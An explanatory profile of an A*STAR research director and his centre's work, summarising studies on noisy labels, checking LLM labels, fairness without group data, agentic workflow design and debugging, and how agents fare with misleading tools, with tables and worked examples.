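| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 32.0% | 1.6% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
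| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.2% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 52.1% | 54.2% |

Co-teaching came first in all six tests with heavy noise, and F-correction in all three with light noise. The comparison with MentorNet is the most informative, because Co-teaching differs from it mainly in the exchange between two networks. The exchange helped in every test, by 14 points on CIFAR-10 with pair noise but by only one to three points in most others. The figures average the last ten of 200 passes, by which time ordinary training has memorised many wrong labels, so stopping ordinary training early would have narrowed its gap with Co-teaching.

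The method's main practical weakness is that it needs the noise rate. The team used the true rate, which they knew because they had added the noise themselves, and suggested estimating it from separate validation data when it is unknown. On MNIST with pair noise, setting the noise rate (τ) a quarter too low cut accuracy from 87.6% to 77.9%. Setting it a quarter too high raised accuracy to 97.9%, because the method always keeps some wrong labels at the true rate, but setting it half too high lowered accuracy to 69.5%.

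Co-teaching also cannot distinguish a wrong label from a right label on an unusual example, because both produce a high loss. In the batch of ten, A rejects photo 6 and B rejects photo 5, although both labels are right. The risk of rejecting correctly labelled examples is greatest for rare categories, which a network learns late. The tests could not show this, because the three data sets have balanced categories and the added noise did not depend on how hard each image was.

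Researchers were still working on this in 2026, when *Learning on Imbalanced Noisy Data via Debiased Sample Selection and LLM-Driven Annotation* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2026) combined a selection step that corrects for such bias with new labels from a language model. Label noise also affects language models trained on people's judgements of their answers. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the standard methods for assuming that these judgements contain no errors and that everyone has the same preferences.

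### Checking labels from language models

Language models now write many data labels, which is cheaper than paying people. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) reported that these labels still fell short of human quality, and they also used models to look for likely errors. Chen, Yin and Tsang use a second, very different model to check the labels.

Their method sorts short texts, such as customers' questions to a bank, into categories. The user labels 5% of the texts. A small model called MiniLM, which turns sentences into lists of numbers, gives each remaining text the category whose labelled examples are most similar to it. A large language model labels the same texts twice, once unaided and once with MiniLM's label as a hint. If all three labels for a text agree, the method accepts that label. Otherwise it takes a majority vote among the most similar texts with accepted or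 user-written labels. It then repeats the vote with a larger pool for texts whose label changed.

The ratio of agreements to disagreements also measures quality, and it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. If the models agree on 600 texts out of 1,000, the ratio is 1.5. Across the test data sets, its correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the language model.

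The largest gains came with Llama 3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a set of requests to a digital assistant rose from 32.5% to 82.4%. Most of that gain came from the small model and the user's labels, which together reached 79.0% without a language model. Across all eight data sets, the full method beat the small model alone by 2.6 to 10.9 points.

With the stronger GPT-4o mini, the method improved on the language model's own labels in only five of the eight sets. One of those five results is doubtful, because the method's results on the banking questions are identical for GPT-4o mini and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, even in the variation between runs, which suggests a copying error. On another set, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 67.1% while the agreement ratio rose from 0.74 to 1.66. A user without correct answers to check against would have taken the higher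 ratio for an improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that two models can agree because they share a bias.

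## Directing CFAR: trustworthy AI research and public statements

A*STAR founded CFAR in 2022, the year Tsang became its director. A*STAR describes the centre's work as "use-inspired" fundamental research, meaning basic research with a practical use in mind. In September and October 2026, A*STAR announced that EMNLP, a conference on language processing, had accepted 12 of the centre's papers and that NeurIPS had accepted 11.

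A*STAR's *Fundamental AI* lists the centre's earlier research areas as Resilient and Safe AI, Sustainable AI, Theory and Optimisation in AI, and Artificial General Intelligence. By 2026 A*STAR had replaced them with Agentic Super Intelligence, AI for Transdisciplinary Science, Ethical and Trustworthy AI, and Optimisation in AI. The goal of the super intelligence pillar is autonomous agents that "amplify human expertise", which is milder than its name suggests. Trustworthy AI covers safety, fairness, robustness and transparency, and the centre's papers under that label deal with very different properties.

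CFAR is now part of a larger A*STAR body, the Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (IAIC). A*STAR lists Tsang as CFAR's research director on the institute's management page. Marcus Tan heads a separate group for safety and security, so Tsang does not run all of the institute's safety work. Joey Zhou, Tsang's long-standing co-author, heads another group for applied AI systems and agents.

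A*STAR gives no start date for this arrangement. The institute existed by 30 September 2026, when the programme for Tech Week Singapore's *Designing Trustworthy AI* (2026) listed Tan as a speaker from IAIC. In June 2026 A*STAR still described the researchers who wrote a CFAR paper as staff of the centre and the Institute of High Performance Computing (IHPC), so the change may have come that summer.

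### National programmes

According to A*STAR, Tsang has led the work on trustworthy foundation models in Singapore's National Multimodal Large Language Model Programme since 2024. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, and multimodal ones handle speech or images as well as text. A*STAR (2023) announced the programme on 4 December 2023, with S$70 million from the National Research Foundation. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, runs it with A*STAR and AI Singapore, a national AI programme.

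IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme* describes a two-year effort to train researchers, help companies build products, and study how language models work and how to govern them. The programme has produced two families of models for South-East Asian languages. Another A*STAR institute built MERaLiON, which also processes speech, and AI Singapore built SEA-LION. IMDA gives no separate budget or results for the work on trustworthy models.

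Tsang leads one of the two teams funded under AI Singapore's materials design challenge, according to AI Singapore's *S$20M research funding to address challenges* (2023). His biography says that he oversees the challenge. The challenge is to find materials that weigh half as much as current ones and work at least as well. AI Singapore organised it with the defence ministry and DSO National Laboratories, a defence research organisation, and wants results with both military and civilian uses. It chose two of nine proposals and offered each team up to S$4 million over three years. Teams that reach a second stage can get up to S$5 million more over two years.

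Tsang's team includes researchers from A*STAR, NTU and the University of California, San Diego. According to A*STAR's *Grant Awards*, they planned to combine generative models, which propose candidate materials, with discriminative models, and to build in expert knowledge from the start. They began with composites and high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in similar amounts. Tsang's 2026 publications on dblp include a materials design platform called GenMatLab and a paper on composites. The team does not seem to have announced a lighter prototype or a second-stage award.

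The maritime AI programme started in October 2022, according to A*STAR. The Singapore Maritime Institute gave IHPC S$4.78 million to lead it, according to the country's port authority (MPA, 2022). A*STAR signed up seven industry partners, and the first projects included detecting near collisions and predicting when ships need maintenance. In the second phase, IHPC is working with the logistics company PSA BDP on shipping disruptions. Xiuju Fu of IHPC directs the programme, and Tsang's biography gives no details of his oversight.

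### Fairness without group records

Fu and Tsang also co-wrote a study of fairness, *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in a journal in 2025. To check whether a classifier treats women and ethnic minorities as well as everyone else, a lender has to know who belongs to which group, but privacy rules often prevent it from recording this. In the study, the lender knows only α, a lower limit on each group's share of the people in the data.

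Li and colleagues define fairness in terms of accuracy. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they try to make the classifier as accurate as possible for the group for which it is least accurate. They do not require it to approve loans at the same rate in every group.

With N training examples, their method tries to minimise

(1/Nα) Σᵢ ℓᵢ, for i = 1 to Nα,

where ℓ₁ is the largest loss, ℓ₂ the second largest, and so on. This is the average loss of the Nα examples the classifier handles worst. No group with at least Nα members can have a higher average, so the formula sets a ceiling for every group, however the groups are drawn. Suppose five people have losses of 2.0, 1.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and α is 0.4. The two largest losses average 1.8. If the worst-off group really consists of the first and third person, its average loss is 1.25, well under the ceiling.

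Earlier methods gave the most weight in training to the examples with the largest losses. Li and colleagues instead weight each example by how much learning from it would help the worst Nα. They measure this with gradients. An example's gradient lists how fast its loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes, and if two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. The weight of example i is

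wᵢ = max(vᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(vⱼ, 0), with vᵢ = g · gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the example's own gradient and g is the average gradient of the worst Nα. For a model with two parameters, the five people might have these gradients:

| Person | Loss | Gradient gᵢ | vᵢ, with g = (2, 0) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | (3, 1) | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.6 | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | (1, 2) | 2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.4 | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
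| E | 0.3 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

B and C get the same weight, although B's loss is more than three times as large. D gets none, because learning from D would raise the average loss of A and B.

An organisation can estimate α without finding out anyone's group for certain. Each person flips a coin. If it lands tails, they say truthfully whether they belong to the group. If it lands heads, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Members therefore say yes three quarters of the time and everyone else one quarter, so if β is the share of yes answers, α = 2β − 1/2. If 30% say yes, the group makes up about 10%. The estimate is poor for small groups. With 1,000 respondents and a group of 2.74%, the smallest in the study's tests, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, about as large as the group.

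Li and colleagues tested the method on four standard data sets. The tasks were to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, passes the bar exam or reoffends, and to identify hair colour in photos of faces. They divided people into four groups by gender and race, or by gender and age for the photos. The table gives the accuracy for the worst-off group, averaged over ten runs. DRO, CVaR and BPF are earlier methods that also use only α, while MMPF uses everyone's group labels during training.

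| Task | α | DRO | CVaR | BPF | Li and colleagues | MMPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4.78% | 69.7% | 69.9% | 76.9% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Bar exam | 2.74% | 56.1% | 57.1% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| Reoffending | 9.46% | 47.7% | 48.8% | 56.4% | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Hair colour | 7.23% | 45.9% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.6% |

On every task, the new method beat the other three that use only α. Its lead over BPF ranged from 0.8 points on hair colour to 8.2 on reoffending. Its small lead over MMPF on reoffending is within the variation between runs. The comparison leaves out ordinary training, so it does not show how much the worst-off group gained from any of these methods.

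Accuracy can also overstate how well a classifier does on the income task. Only one person in five earns over $50,000, so a program that always predicted a low income would be right 80% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore also calculated the F1 score, which ignores correct predictions of low income. The worst-off group's score was 0.50, compared with 0.41 for BPF. At 0.50, a classifier makes about two mistakes for every high earner it correctly identifies.

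In these tests Li and colleagues calculated α from the true groups, and they did not test the effect of a wrong value. The formula suggests that if α is too high, the ceiling no longer holds. In the example, if A alone made up the worst-off group, its loss of 2.0 would exceed the ceiling of 1.8. If α is too low, the ceiling holds but is looser, and training concentrates on a few of the hardest examples. CVaR, which trains only on the worst Nα examples, shows how much this can reduce accuracy.

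This method targets examples with high losses, but some of them have high losses because their labels are wrong, which is why Co-teaching drops such examples. Li and colleagues offer a variant that first removes examples whose gradients are unlike the rest. On the reoffending task, this variant raised overall accuracy only from 66.3% to 66.9%.

### Building and repairing agentic workflows

According to his biography, Tsang leads research on trustworthy agentic workflows and "agentic debuggers". An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that chooses its own actions, such as searching the web or running code. An agentic workflow is a sequence of steps that one or more agents plan and carry out, often with tools.

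Some systems have a language model write the workflow as a Python program, so mistakes appear only when the program runs. *MermaidFlow* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the model first write a plan, separate from the program, as a graph in Mermaid, a simple text language for diagrams. Each box is a step of a fixed type, and the arrows show where each step's output goes. A new step may go between two others only if it can take the first step's output as input and its own output suits the second.

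The search for a good workflow imitates evolution. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks two earlier workflows, favouring those with high scores.
2. A language model makes four new ones by adding, removing, changing or reconnecting steps, or occasionally by swapping parts between the two.
3. A checker rejects any graph that breaks the rules, and the system generates a replacement.
4. A language model picks the most promising graph, and the system tests it on sample problems and records the score.

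These "safety" constraints, as the paper's subtitle calls them, cover only the workflow's structure, so a workflow can pass every check and still give wrong answers or do something harmful. The guarantee of a valid structure also covers only the graph, which a language model then translates into Python. The translated code was valid more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for AFlow, a rival that edits Python directly.

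Zheng and colleagues ran 20 rounds on each of four benchmarks in mathematics and programming, using the small model GPT-4o mini throughout. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Model alone | Best rival | MermaidFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.6 | 91.5 | 92.4 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 46.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 87.5 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
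| MBPP (programming) | 70.3 | 82.2 | 82.3 |

The best rival workflows improved on the model alone by nearly as much, so most of the gain comes from using any workflow. The largest lead over a rival, on MATH, is about 13 of the 486 test problems, and the higher rate of valid code is a stronger result than that lead.

*SkillTracer* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2026) fits the description of an agentic debugger. It is for agents that carry out long web tasks using skills, which are reusable multi-step routines. When a task fails, the agent often cannot tell which step went wrong. SkillTracer represents each skill as a graph with checks between the steps, finds the step that failed and repairs only that part. It improved success rates by 17.7% on average over strong competing methods. dblp also lists papers from Tsang's group on attacks against AI models and on overseeing agents while they run.

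### Agents with unreliable tools

A well-built workflow can still fail if its tools return false information. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) investigated whether an agent does worse with a misleading tool than with no information. They kept the agents' instructions, available actions and limits the same, and changed only whether the tool returned correct information, misleading information or nothing useful. In the last case, the agent had to rely on its own knowledge.

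In the main tests, agents searched Wikipedia-like pages to answer questions that require several facts (HotpotQA) or to check claims (FEVER). Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test on school mathematics with a calculator that gave results about 10% off. HotpotQA scores are F1, which here measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one, from 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

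| Task | Model | Correct information | None | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Misleading information was worse than none in every case. For example, GPT-4o could answer many of the questions from memory but scored almost nothing with the bad tool. The wrong pages in the table were often obviously irrelevant, but even when Zhang and colleagues used wrong pages on related subjects, Qwen scored only 9.5.

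These tests are harsh because the search tool never returns the right page. When only the first search went wrong, Qwen recovered to 39.1, well above its score without information. Yet Zhang and colleagues also report that corrupting only the first search caused a large share of Qwen's total performance loss. These results are hard to reconcile unless the kind of wrong page matters a lot.

The scores also count wrong answers and missing answers the same way, so they do not prove that the agents believed what they read. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), a later study of 14 models, measured this more directly. Agents adopted false web search results 68.0% of the time, sometimes after questioning the result or stating the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that when Qwen expressed doubt, it failed more often than it recovered.

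Simple remedies had limited success. Warning the agents that tools might be unreliable helped a little. Repeating each search and rejecting inconsistent results helped Qwen but harmed Llama. At high rates of corruption, this check caught nearly all the false results Qwen received, but its scores rose only modestly because it then had to rely on its own limited knowledge. Instructions to verify results worked better in the later study, where they led agents to adopt fewer false results from all three tools tested.

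### Public statements

Tsang has said little in public about AI beyond his research. In his *Director's Message*, he praises CFAR's researchers and presents the centre as a place for fundamental research and training young scientists, but does not discuss risk.

In June 2026 Tsang told A*STAR's research magazine that people outside fairness research could use the fairness method far more easily if it became a routine part of how developers build AI. The method is not yet ready for that, because it needs a separate gradient for every training example. For the face photos, Li and colleagues used only the last few layers of the network. A*STAR reported that the team was working to reduce the amount of computation it needs and hoped to work with policymakers on better measures of who is worst off.

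In announcing CFAR's *Foundations for Trustworthy and Safe Intelligence Workshop* (2026), A*STAR called trustworthiness, safety and reliability a "foundational challenge" as AI systems become more powerful. The announcement does not quote Tsang.

Tsang is not among the more than 100 contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The only contributor listed with an A*STAR affiliation is Tan Yong Khiam, who is also at NTU. Tsang's absence is not evidence that he disagrees with the document. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risks from AI, AI regulation or a pause in AI development, and his views on these subjects cannot be inferred from his research.
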